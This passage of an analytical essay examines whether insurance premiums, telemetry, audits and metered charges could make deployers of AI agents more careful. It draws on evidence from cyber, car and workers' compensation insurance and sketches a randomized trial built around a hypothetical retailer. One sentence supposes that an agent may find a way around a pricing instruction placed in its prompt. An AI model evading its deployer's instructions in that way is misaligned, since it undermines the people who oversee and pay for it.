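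- **Policyholder.** Insurers put more effort into preventing losses at large firms because one inspection can protect a large policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others.
- **Risk.** In some studies, insurance for small, frequent pollution made firms pollute more. Insurance for rare, serious pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced it.
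- **Insurer.** Specialist insurers and mutuals tend to prevent more losses than others do.
- **Market.** Competition can push insurers to prevent losses so that they can charge less. It can also push them to drop requirements that annoy customers.

Trout applies the framework to the companies that develop the most advanced AI and does not measure the size of these effects. If the pollution results carry over to deployers, insurance might make the retailer's everyday refund mistakes slightly more common, while an insurer facing the $5 million leak would have good reason to help prevent it.

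### Whether insurers make good regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are more optimistic. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), they argue that insurers could encourage safe behaviour better than governments. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of their article, explains that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss it prevents. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers.

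Ben-Shahar and Logue also argue that prices can work better than rules. If an insurer takes $20,000 off the premium for the matching software, the invented retailer buys it for $15,000. A second retailer does not, because its older systems would raise the cost to $25,000. A government rule requiring the software would make the second retailer buy it too, at $5,000 more than the cost of the harm it prevented.

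Some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples involve precautions that also protect other people. Car insurers often give a 20 per cent discount for Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners buy too few of the devices. An insurer that covers many of those cars gets more of the benefit than any one owner does. Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers adjusted each employer's premiums to its claims, especially at larger firms.

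Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, see strict limits to what insurers can do. Critics like them point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that helped policyholders avoid liability through token compliance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes their broader objection that insurers' safety work mostly patches a problem that insurance created. The $20,000 discount fits this description because the insurance had removed the retailer's reason to buy the software and the discount restored it.

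The disagreement is partly about what to compare insurance with. Ben-Shahar and Logue mostly compare insurers with government regulators, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare insured firms with uninsured ones. For a solvent deployer whose victims file claims, Abraham and Schwarcz seem right that insurance can do little more than offset the carelessness it causes. But compulsory insurance could make a deployer that can't pay, such as the small shop, more careful than it would be uninsured. Even Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' incentives will not always match society's.

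Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that a single insurer gains in the short term when its customers become safer, but that insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. Other scholars dispute that insurers act on this shared interest.

Medical insurance is one of the best examples of insurers preventing harm. When premiums for anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. According to Trout and colleagues, they turned the findings into recommended practices, and doctors who adopted these paid 15 to 25 per cent less. Deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to about one in 100,000 by the 1990s, though other medical advances probably contributed.

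### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

There is evidence that insurance can increase harm. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) found that more car insurance led to more road deaths in the United States. They studied the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. Because cautious people may be more likely to buy insurance, simply comparing insured and uninsured drivers could mislead, so they used instrumental variables, a method that looks for changes in insurance with an outside cause, such as a new law.

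They also studied no-fault laws, which limit injured people's right to sue and have them claim mainly from their own insurers. These laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, according to the study's abstract, though NBER's summary of the study, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10 per cent. The summary suggests that drivers who have less to lose may speed, not wear a seat belt, keep an old car without airbags, or drive more.

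A later paper, *On the Road Again*, found that states which raised the minimum amount of cover between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher death rates afterwards. But the effect of no-fault laws is disputed. Trout cites a review of the many studies comparing no-fault states with others. The review found no conclusive evidence that the laws increase accidents.

Drivers can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to be careful whatever their insurance pays. A retailer whose agent sends a refund to the wrong person is in no physical danger, so insurance could weaken its incentive to be careful more than it weakens a driver's. However, a firm's software is easier to inspect than a driver's attention. These studies should concern any government that makes small deployers buy insurance. If the premium ignores safeguards, the requirement will help compensate victims but may also lead to more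 harm.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent because it also covers firms whose software changes quickly and whose precautions are hard to see. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers did little to make their customers safer.

Most of these insurers assess customers with long questionnaires. A firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, even if the system is badly set up. Insurers could run better tests, but brokers and customers press them to keep the process simple, and customers who dislike the tests can switch insurers. Most premiums therefore depend on revenue or industry, and a firm that spends more on security gets little of that money back through lower premiums.

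Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers often don't know which safeguards work. After an attack, the insurer supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. The lawyers sometimes keep the findings off the record because victims could use them in court, so the insurer may never learn which safeguards the firm had in place. This secrecy lowers what the firm owes without making the next attack less likely.

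Trout replies that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity, because it rises as a firm grows. This helps only a little with AI agents, because a premium based on revenue doesn't change when the retailer doubles its agent's tasks. Trout's stronger point is that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed to require safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. Trout shares the concern about lawyers and thinks only policy changes, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability, can solve it.

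### What cyber insurers' loss ratios show

Trout and colleagues offer evidence that good cyber insurers reduce losses. They compare loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) across the twenty largest US cyber insurance groups. The best-performing quarter of the groups averaged 29 per cent. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups was 53 percentage points in 2019 and grew to 74 points in 2020, during a surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's data and demand payment. Trout and colleagues conclude that careful selection of customers, required safeguards and safety advice must all have contributed, because accurate pricing alone could not explain so large a gap.

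However, they sorted the insurers by loss ratio, so the best quarter was bound to look good. Suppose all twenty groups were equally skilled and their loss ratios differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The five lowest would still average about 53 points less than the five highest. A surge in ransomware would widen the gap by chance, because a few very large claims would hit some insurers and miss others. Evidence that the same insurers did well every year would be more convincing. Trout and colleagues do mention two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, that combine insurance with safety services and report similarly low ratios.

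Even a lasting difference in loss ratios may not reflect a difference in harm. Suppose an insurer charges the hypothetical retailer $50,000 to cover $40,000 of expected claims, a loss ratio of 80 per cent.

| What the insurer does | Premium per retailer | Expected claims | Loss ratio | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | $40,000 | 80% | None |
| Gets the retailer to install the software, keeps its price | $50,000 | $20,000 | 40% | $20,000 |
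| Accepts only retailers that already have the software | $50,000 | $20,000 | 40% | None |
| Doubles its price | $100,000 | $40,000 | 40% | None |
| Gets the retailer to install the software, halves its price | $25,000 | $20,000 | 80% | $20,000 |

A low ratio can therefore come from prevention, selection or high prices. An insurer that prevents a lot of harm may not have a low ratio if it passes the savings on to its customers. Selection alone sends riskier retailers to another insurer or leaves them uninsured.

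Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent among insured firms and by about 250 per cent across the whole economy. This is better evidence because it measures losses without dividing them by premiums. But firms that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously, and insurers turn away some that don't. The survey makes it more plausible that insurers helped, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from their help and how much from selection.

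Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance reduces harm, partly because criminals may target firms they expect to be insured. Attackers could likewise target deployers of AI agents if they learned which ones could pay. This is less of a concern for accidental errors, such as the retailer's wrong refunds.

### Deductibles and shared losses

The simplest way to keep a policyholder careful is to make it pay part of each loss. The matching software prevents ten incidents a year, so with a $500 deductible the software would save the retailer $5,000 a year in uninsured losses. The deductible would have to exceed $1,500 for the software to pay for itself without a discount. If the retailer instead paid a fixed share of every loss, that share would have to exceed 75 per cent.

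By then the retailer has little insurance left, which is why Abraham and Schwarcz regard deductibles as an absence of insurance rather than a tool for managing it. Trout thinks this is misleading because even a small deductible can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour, and cites evidence from a large American health insurance experiment. A firm may look into a mistake that costs it $500 and ignore one that costs it nothing. A small deductible also reduces the discount that the insurer has to offer. With a $500 deductible, the retailer would buy the software if the discount were above $10,000.

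A deductible leaves the policyholder with risk it wanted to get rid of. A small deployer may be unable to pay its share after a serious accident, and then the victims lose that part of their compensation. An insurer can suspect that a deductible isn't making a firm more careful if small incidents disappear from the firm's reports while customers complain as often as before.

Insurers don't always use deductibles or make policyholders share losses. The older paper *Liability and Liability Insurance* found that American doctors had almost complete malpractice cover, with neither.

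### Premiums that follow past claims

An insurer can also raise or lower the premium at renewal based on the customer's claims, which is called experience rating. This is cheap because the insurer already has the records, but it's slow. After a year with the software, the invented retailer would have about ten claims instead of twenty. Under the traditional credibility rule, which gives a short record little weight, its premium would fall by only about $1,900. For the premium to fall by $15,000, the record would need a weight of 0.75, which would take about 61 years at ten claims a year.

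Experience rating works better for large firms, which have enough claims to show a real change within a few years. It works badly when claims arrive long after the mistake, as with asbestos, where some of the firms responsible had closed by the time their victims sued.

It also rewards a deployer for having fewer claims, whether or not the deployer causes less harm. Suppose eight of the retailer's twenty injured customers usually complain, and the retailer makes its complaint form so tedious that only four do. Its claims fall from $16,000 to $8,000, while its customers still lose $40,000. Trout considers this gap between liability and harm the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail. Some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching them how to avoid lawsuits. An insurer could look for signs of this problem by surveying a sample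 of the retailer's customers, or by comparing claims with refunds that staff later corrected.

### Audits and required safeguards

An insurer can check whether the software is running and lower the premium straight away, instead of waiting for claims. But the software prevents only $5,000 more harm a year than it costs. If the audit costs more than that, the retailer and insurer together would be better off with neither the software nor the audit. A retailer ten times as large, with costs and losses ten times as high, would gain $50,000 from the software and could easily justify the same audit. An audit is also easier to justify if it checks several safeguards at once.

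Trout and colleagues recommend testing agents about every quarter and auditing all the safeguards once a year. Each audit would have two rounds, with time in between to fix any problems. Firms that fixed them would keep their terms, and the others would pay more or lose their cover at renewal. This would probably be too expensive for the invented retailer, whose expected harm is $40,000, but it could suit a bank whose agents move millions of dollars.

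An audit can fail because the retailer prepares for it and relaxes afterwards, or because the auditor gets its work from the firms it inspects. If firms that pass have as many incidents as firms that fail, the audit is measuring the wrong things. Unannounced tests would help show whether the software stays on for the rest of the year.

An insurer can also make a safeguard a condition of cover. This may work better for rare, large losses, since Xu and colleagues found that pricing alone left the largest losses unchanged. For example, the insurer could refuse to cover the $5 million leak unless the agent can open only one customer's record at a time.

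Requiring a safeguard can be wasteful, because a deployer must use it even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. And if the insurer refuses to pay because the deployer switched a required safeguard off, the deployer's customers may bear the loss. For compulsory cover, a law could make the insurer pay the victims first and then let it recover the money from the deployer.

Competition makes it hard for insurers to insist on precautions. Trout and colleagues think that cyber insurers could have lessened the ransomware surge by requiring multi-factor authentication much earlier, but underwriters had little leverage while insurers were competing hard for customers. Schwarcz and Wolff note that insurers doubled or tripled many firms' premiums after the surge. When insurers exclude AI altogether, deployers have no insurer to require precautions of them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat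 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal".

Insurers may also hesitate to give detailed safety advice because courts can hold them liable if it turns out to be bad.

### Live telemetry and its privacy costs

Telemetry could show the insurer every day whether the matching software is on. Once the connection is set up, each check costs very little, so even a small retailer could earn the discount. Trout and colleagues suggest that the data could also show how often the provider's filters block the agent's requests, and whether the agent stops for human approval when it should. The insurer would then notice if a firm that had promised human approval of every large refund stopped requiring it.

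The telemetry used to set premiums can expose people who never agreed to share their data. A full trace of an agent handling a refund may include the customer's name, address, purchases and complaint. The retailer gets a lower premium while its customers lose some privacy. A large store of traces is also attractive to thieves.

Telemetry may also reveal business secrets. The number of tasks may indicate how much a retailer sells, and the agent's standing instructions may show how the retailer negotiates with unhappy customers. An insurer that covers rival retailers would hold this information about all of them. Model providers have secrets too. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators might one day examine a model's internal processing after an accident, but consider this impractical for now, partly because providers would have to give such extensive access.

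For the retailer, the insurer could manage with just daily totals for each class of action, the share of refunds that the software checked, and the number it blocked. The retailer could keep the full traces and open only the relevant ones after a claim. Trout and colleagues would offer lower premiums to firms that give testers deeper access, though they accept that this access has security and operating costs. Such discounts should not be so large that deployers hand over customers' messages when totals would be enough.

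A detailed record can also be used against the firm that keeps it. If a trace shows that staff ignored three warnings before a leak, the victims' lawyers will want it, and the firm's own lawyers may advise against keeping such traces. This was one of the problems in cyber insurance. A law that requires firms to keep records and report serious incidents would give them less freedom to follow such advice.

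### Misreported use and hidden incidents

A deployer has a reason to understate its use or overstate its safeguards whenever a charge depends on its own reports. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose.

Checking every answer would be expensive. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method, in which the insurer accepts most answers and investigates only customers that make a claim. If it finds a serious false statement that affected the policy, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay.

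This may not be enough to deter lying. Suppose the invented retailer falsely reports that it has the matching software and pays a premium of $20,000 instead of $40,000. If the insurer finds out, it cancels the policy, refunds the premium and leaves the retailer to pay the $40,000 of losses. Buying the software and reporting honestly costs $35,000. Lying is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 75 per cent, because a retailer that gets caught is no worse off than if it had never bought insurance. A fine would lower that threshold, and telemetry from the model provider would raise the chance of discovery, as long as the retailer can't alter it.

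Checking after a claim works even less well for rare disasters. The hypothetical small shop has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error each year, so it could misreport its safeguards for decades before a claim prompted a check. If the insurer then cancelled the policy, the victims could recover at most the shop's $100,000. The insurer therefore has to check such deployers' safeguards before anything goes wrong.

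Incidents are harder to verify than safeguards because the insurer may not know that one has occurred. If reporting a near miss always raises the premium, staff will stop reporting them. An insurer could leave the premium unchanged when a firm reports a near miss promptly, and penalise only firms that hide one. The insurer would give up some pricing information, but it would learn about failures before they became expensive.

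A deployer can also lower its bill while reporting truthfully, by changing how it works. It might combine several actions into one, or move work to an agent that the insurer doesn't meter. The clearest sign is a bill that falls while the underlying business stays the same. If the retailer's metered refunds drop by half but its bank records show as much money going back to customers as before, the insurer should find out who or what is now issuing the refunds.

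## Checking whether pricing by risk changes behaviour

An insurer can confirm that a retailer has installed a safeguard, but may not know whether the premium prompted it or whether fewer customers lost money afterwards. No published study appears to have measured how a metered charge on AI agents affects harm. There is little to measure so far, because the risk from the most advanced agents is, according to Trout and colleagues, "largely unpriced and invisible". A before-and-after comparison could also mislead. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. If incidents fell after a charge began, that caution could be the cause.

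The evidence therefore has to come from fields where insurers have priced risk this way for longer, mainly car insurance and insurance for injuries at work.

### Car insurance by the mile

The economist William Vickrey argued in 1968 that a fixed annual premium makes people drive too much, because driving another mile adds nothing to their insurance bill. Even a driver who pays by the mile may pay too little, because many crashes involve two cars. Marginal Revolution's *Should Californians walk more?* (2006) explains that each driver pays, on average, half the cost of such a crash, even though it would not have happened if either of them had stayed at home.

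Suppose *N* cars share the roads, any two of them have a probability *q* of colliding in a year, and a collision costs *D*. One more car adds *N* possible pairs, and therefore *qDN* of expected harm. If the two drivers in each crash split the cost, the new driver expects to pay *qDN*/2 and the other drivers pay the rest. A premium equal to the new driver's own expected claims is therefore half what it should be. The formula overstates the gap if a reckless driver would have hit some other car anyway, as Marginal Revolution points out.

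*The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2006) estimated the size of this effect from average insurance premiums and claims costs in each American state. In California, one additional typical driver raised other people's insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year. *Erratum* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2007) corrected the paper. *Traffic congestion and accident externality*, a later study that applied the same method to Japan, gives the range for California as $1,725 to $2,432, so the lower maximum is probably safer to use. For Kyoto, where traffic is about as dense, the study found only $248 to $802.

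Aaron Edlin modelled what would happen if insurers charged by the mile. The best-known projection is in *Pay-As-You-Drive Auto Insurance* (2008), where Jason Bordoff and Pascal Noel projected that Americans would drive 8 per cent less if everyone paid this way, with benefits worth $50 billion to $60 billion a year. Nobody has observed such a change, and the projection depends on assumptions about how drivers respond to the cost of a mile. Stockholm's congestion charge showed that drivers can respond to a price per trip, but the fact that Lemonade charges by the mile does not by itself show that its customers drive less.

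The two-car problem does not affect the hypothetical retailer's wrong refunds. Each involves one agent and a customer who did nothing to cause the error, so the retailer is responsible for the whole four cents. But if two companies' agents negotiate with each other and a bad contract results only when both make a mistake, charging each company for half the loss would leave both paying too little for the next negotiation.

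### Separating safer driving from safer drivers

Many car insurers now use telematics, devices or apps that record how people drive. These programmes are hard to judge mainly because careful drivers have more reason to join. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated this effect from changes in how people drove after joining. They used records of more than a million drivers at a large American insurer, covering 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

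New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and it could beep when the driver did something that would lower the discount. Drivers got a small discount for joining, averaging 4.6 per cent in part of the data. Those who finished had their price adjusted again at renewal, and the new price continued after the device was removed. This adjustment averaged a 7 per cent discount, or about $44 on the average six-month premium of $632.

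Jin and Vasserman compared each driver's claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change over the same period among drivers who had never joined. Claims were 23 per cent lower during the monitored period. The device was in the car for an average of only 142 days of the six months, so they estimate that monitoring for the full period would have cut claims by about 30 per cent. They found no similar difference between later periods, when nobody had a device, which makes it less likely that the two groups' claims were changing at different rates anyway.

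Safer driving under monitoring explained 64 per cent of the gap in claims between drivers who joined and drivers who didn't. The other 36 per cent arose because the drivers who joined were already safer. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to monitoring would have overstated its effect by more than half.

The 30 per cent figure applies only to drivers who chose monitoring, and those who refused may be less able to change how they drive. The study also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. Because the figure compares claims during monitoring with claims in the months afterwards, it also means that claims rose again once the device was gone, when drivers had already secured their discount.

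### Less braking, but as many miles

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019), in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, found that drivers in another programme braked hard 21 per cent less often after six months, but their mileage did not fall between the first week and the twenty-sixth. This suggests that metering may not reduce activity, though it isn't decisive because the discount depended on driving behaviour in general and was not a plain price per mile. All the drivers had also chosen to join, so some of the improvement in braking might have happened without the programme.

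Hard braking matters only if it leads to crashes. *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (Reimers and Shiller, 2018) examines fatal accidents instead. Insurers launched their monitoring programmes at different times in different states, and the paper uses those differences to estimate the programmes' effect. Between 1994 and 2014, each additional insurer offering monitoring in a state was associated with a 1.6 per cent fall in the number of vehicles involved in fatal accidents. The pattern also held for accidents that a state's cars had in other states, a check meant to rule out improvements to local roads as the cause.

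They then estimated the effect per monitored driver. The average state had 2.88 programmes in 2014, which implies a fall of about 4.6 per cent. Surveys suggested that 9 per cent of drivers had enrolled, so each enrolled driver's risk would have fallen by about half.

That last step looks unreliable. Jin and Vasserman cite an industry estimate that monitoring accounted for under 4 per cent of the market in 2014. The same calculation with 4 per cent instead of 9 gives an impossible fall of 115 per cent. Jin and Vasserman also found that, for the insurer they studied, Reimers and Shiller date the programme's start up to four years too early in some states, apparently by counting trials. The 1.6 per cent may reflect a real improvement, but it cannot be used to estimate the effect on an individual driver.

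Reimers and Shiller found that most of the benefit came within three years of a programme's launch, and that later effects were small and not statistically significant. They think the programmes paid drivers to make an effort while they were monitored but did not give them lasting habits.

### Trials that assigned the money at random

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when drivers choose whether to join a programme. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 2,020 customers of the American insurer Progressive. An app already recorded how long they held their phones while driving, and the median was 216 seconds per hour. The trial randomly assigned them to six groups for seven weeks. One group received nothing extra, and the other five received money, a weekly message comparing them with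 similar drivers, or both.

| What drivers received | Change in phone use against the control group, seconds per hour | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly comparison only | −22 | −51 to +6 |
| Up to $50 at the end, no comparison | −18 | −46 to +10 |
| Up to $50 at the end, with comparison | −38 | −69 to −8 |
| Up to $7.15 a week, with comparison | −56 | −87 to −26 |
| Up to $14.29 a week, with comparison | −42 | −72 to −13 |

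Only the three groups that got both money and messages improved by a statistically significant amount, with falls of 15 to 21 per cent. Doubling the weekly payment did not help. A single payment at the end, which is close to how most insurance discounts work, had no clear effect by itself. It may still have helped, since the estimated range includes a fall of 46 seconds and none of the five groups differed significantly from another.

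AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) describes a second trial, which tested a payment for safe driving in general. An app recorded speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and phone use by 1,449 drivers. After six weeks of recording, some drivers got weekly feedback for twelve weeks and could earn up to $100. They sped 11 to 13 per cent less and braked hard 16 to 21 per cent less than drivers who were only recorded. Phone use did not change. Because the app recorded both groups, being monitored cannot explain the difference. No group got money without feedback, so the trial can't show how much the money contributed.

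In the AAA Foundation's trial, the improvements lasted through six more weeks of recording after the payments stopped, but in Progressive's trial none remained significant over an average of 40 days. The longer programme may have given drivers time to form habits, or it may be easier to keep braking gently than to keep ignoring a phone.

Both trials paid for safer habits but did not measure crashes. *FEEDBACK trial*, the protocol for an Australian study, describes a plan to enrol 3,610 young drivers and count their police-recorded crashes. Each driver in the paid group starts with AU$120 and loses AU$24 for every month in which they miss a safety target.

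The most dangerous drivers may respond least. *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* found that average drivers sped less often and by smaller margins during paid challenges, while high-risk drivers improved only partly. In Progressive's trial, the quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not improve, while the next quarter improved a lot. Delgado and colleagues suggest that beating the average was too hard a target for the heaviest phone users. A charge that falls with each improvement, however small, would avoid that problem.

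### Why drivers decline monitoring

Only 10 to 20 per cent of new customers finished the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied, although most could expect a discount. Of the drivers who started, 27 per cent dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid monitoring. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) suggests that this may reflect worries about privacy or the effort of driving more carefully. Some people may not want to make another decision. The same drivers passed up an average of $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper insurer. Only 2,109 of the 17,663 customers invited by email joined Progressive's trial, even though it guaranteed participants at least $20.

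Many safe drivers refused monitoring because they disliked it, and competition stopped the insurer from charging unmonitored drivers much more. Refusal therefore persisted, although in theory it should not last. Once the safest drivers accept monitoring, the rest look riskier and their price rises, so the safest of those should accept it too, until only the worst drivers remain unmonitored.

Deployers of AI agents could behave in the same way if telemetry were voluntary. A retailer with a safe agent might refuse monitoring because the data would reveal its sales. A retailer with a risky agent could also stay unmonitored, at a price that safer unmonitored firms help to keep low. Firms that accepted monitoring for a discount would then have few incidents, but most of the difference might have existed before monitoring began.

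### Employers and their injury records

Deployers are firms, so evidence about employers may be more useful than evidence about drivers. Most American employers must buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for workplace injuries without anyone having to prove fault. The premium is roughly the payroll, times a rate for the type of work, times a modifier based on the employer's past claims. For example, a builder with a payroll of $5 million and a rate of $4 per $100 would pay $200,000 with a modifier of 1, or $160,000 if a good record lowered it to 0.8. Payroll is the exposure unit and the modifier rewards care, so this is a close model for a price per agent action that falls when the deployer has fewer incidents.

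Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied how workplace death rates varied with the benefits that employers' insurance had to pay. Around 1990 they estimated that American workplace deaths might be as much as a third higher without workers' compensation. Deaths are a good measure because employers can hardly hide them. But the estimate covers the whole system, of which the modifier is only a part. Small employers' premiums barely depend on their own records, for the same reason that a year of the retailer's claims gets little weight.

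The evidence on less serious injuries is harder to interpret. Most studies find that reported injuries rise when benefits rise, probably in part because workers then have more to gain from reporting them. John Ruser found in 1985 that this rise was smaller at large firms, whose premiums depend more on their own claims. Those firms may have become safer, better at discouraging claims, or both.

A 2002 study by Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon, based on a survey of firms in Quebec, found signs that employers whose premiums followed their own claims did more to prevent injuries, but also managed claims more aggressively, for example by contesting them. A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that tying premiums more closely to a firm's record reduces injuries. In studies that count claims, though, some of the apparent reduction may come from injuries going unreported.

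Claim suppression is a bigger danger with AI agents than with workplace injuries because the people harmed are less likely to know about it. A worker will notice a broken wrist, for example, but a customer may not realise that their refund went to a stranger. The hypothetical retailer could also halve its claims by making its complaint form tedious, and researchers who counted only claims would wrongly conclude that the premium had halved the harm.

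Besides passing a price on to their staff, firms can instruct and dismiss them, while a car insurer can only offer its customers money. Reimers and Shiller cite a case study of a trucking company that cut accidents by 68 per cent by monitoring its drivers, though one company's success is weak evidence about the average. A deployer has even more control over its agents than a firm has over its staff.

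### What carries over to AI agents

A charge could change the behaviour of agents faster and more durably than it changed the behaviour of drivers in the driving studies, because the retailer can lower the refund limit for all its agents in a day and the limit holds until somebody changes it, while a driver has to resist the phone on every trip. The effect could also vanish in a day if a manager under pressure raises the limit again.

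A charge on an agent changes its behaviour only if a person changes its instructions, permissions or model, whereas a driver who brakes hard hears the beep and can adjust. In many firms, the finance department will pay the premium while engineers set the permissions. An annual bill that the engineers never see is similar to the $50 payment at the end of Progressive's trial, which had no clear effect without weekly messages. A weekly report showing the engineers which actions cost the most would probably make the same charge more effective.

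The deployer could put the price into the agent's instructions so that the agent weighs it when choosing what to do. But the agent may misread or find a way around this instruction, as it may with any other.

The rest of the bill also affects whether anyone notices the charge. In late 2025, Anthropic's list prices were $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written for Claude Haiku 4.5, and $5 and $25 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose the retailer's agent reads 18,000 of its 20,000 tokens and writes the other 2,000.

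| Cost per task for the invented retailer | Cents |
|---|---|
| Tokens at the Haiku 4.5 price | 2.8 |
| Tokens at the Opus 4.5 price | 14.0 |
| Charge for expected harm from everyday mistakes | 4.0 |
| Saving in the charge from halving incidents | 2.0 |

The four-cent charge is more than the cheaper model costs and less than a third of what the more expensive one costs, so the retailer would notice it. But taking more care would save the retailer only part of that charge. If switching to the more expensive model halved the incidents, the retailer would save two cents in charges and pay 11.2 cents more for tokens. It would rightly keep the cheaper model, because the switch would prevent only two cents of harm. Researchers who looked only at incidents would conclude that the charge had failed.

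Small sums can still change behaviour. In Jin and Vasserman's data, a discount of about $44 was associated with 30 per cent fewer claims. Reimers and Shiller cite a study in which drivers had 25 per cent fewer accidents when a crash would cost them $235 more. In both cases, though, the drivers' own money was at stake, whereas an engineer does not pay the retailer's premium.

### A trial for deployers

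An insurer could test the charge by randomly assigning premium schedules to deployers. It should randomise by firm rather than by task, because a firm usually sets permissions for all its agents at once. Four schedules would separate the effects that the driving studies leave mixed.

| Premium schedule | Weekly report to engineers | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the year | No | Baseline |
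| Fixed for the year | Yes | Feedback without a price |
| Per action, at a constant rate | Yes | Whether firms drop tasks of little value |
| Per action, at a rate that falls when safeguards are on | Yes | Whether firms also take more care |

Every firm would send the same telemetry, so monitoring could not explain a difference in behaviour between the four schedules. Each firm would also owe the same amount under all four until it changed its tasks or safeguards. For the invented retailer, that amount would be $40,000.

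Regulation may prevent insurers from setting premiums by lottery. Jin and Vasserman note that American car insurers have to publish filings with their pricing rules, and other kinds of insurance often face similar regulation. Progressive's trial avoided the problem by keeping the study's payments separate from the insurance discount. A trial for deployers could do the same. Every firm would pay its normal premium, and a research fund would pay rebates under the assigned schedule. A model provider could also run the trial, since it already counts its customers' usage and could pay the rebates as credits.

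The researchers should assign schedules only after firms have agreed to take part, and should count every firm that starts. If the figures left out firms that quit after bad results, the metered groups would look safer than they were.

#### What to record

Claims alone would miss wrong refunds that customers did not complain about, so the researchers could also compare every refund with the original order. They would have to repay the affected customers they found, and tell the firm at once about any fault still causing losses. If claims fell but the wrong refunds found this way did not, the charge would be suppressing complaints.

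They should also record:

- the number of tasks, and what the dropped ones were worth to the firm
- work that moved to staff or to agents outside the meter, and the mistakes made there
- each change to permissions and safeguards, with its date
- what the firm spent on precautions.

The second item matters most for judging the pricing fairly, because a charge that moves work from the agent back to more error-prone staff would reduce the agent's incidents but increase total harm.

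#### How many firms it needs

Let *μ₁* and *μ₂* be the average number of incidents per firm in two groups, and let *v* measure how much firms' true incident rates differ, as the variance divided by the square of the mean. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

*n = 7.85 × (1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + 2v) / [ln(μ₂/μ₁)]²*

firms for a year. The table applies this to firms like the invented retailer, with twenty incidents a year, and to smaller ones with one incident every five years.

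| Firms in the trial | Firms per group if harm falls by a quarter | Firms per group if harm falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty incidents a year, all equally risky | 11 | 3 |
| Twenty incidents a year on average, risk varies widely (*v* = 1) | 200 | 35 |
| One incident every five years on average, risk varies widely (*v* = 1) | 1,300 | 280 |

Differences between large firms are a bigger problem than the rarity of incidents. The researchers can reduce their effect by comparing each firm with its own record from the year before. If that brought *v* down to 0.25, about 60 firms per group would be enough to detect a fall of a quarter, or 240 for the four schedules. Testing several comparisons at once would raise the number somewhat. Insurers would probably have to pool their customers to find that many large firms using agents for similar work.

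Planted tasks could add evidence where real incidents are few. The researchers could pose as customers and send each agent difficult requests, such as a refund on an order already returned. If agents got 1 per cent of these wrong, about 4,900 planted tasks per group would detect a fall to 0.5 per cent, as long as the firms were similar. This would measure how careful the firms had become with their agents, but not whether they ran fewer tasks.

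The retailer's $40,000 covers only everyday mistakes, not the $5 million leak of customer records, which would add $500,000 a year to expected harm if it happened about once a decade. No trial of this size could detect a change in leaks that rare. Even if all the firms were identical and the charge halved the risk of a leak, each group would need about 490 retailers for a year. The researchers would instead have to record what makes a leak possible, such as how many customer records an agent can open at once. Like phone use for crashes, this is a stand-in, but a fairly direct one.

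After a year, the researchers could return half of the metered firms, chosen at random, to a fixed premium. Drivers' claims rose when the device was removed, but a retailer that has paid for matching software may leave it on. If firms kept their safeguards after metering ended, an insurer could meter each deployer for a limited period and collect far less of its data.
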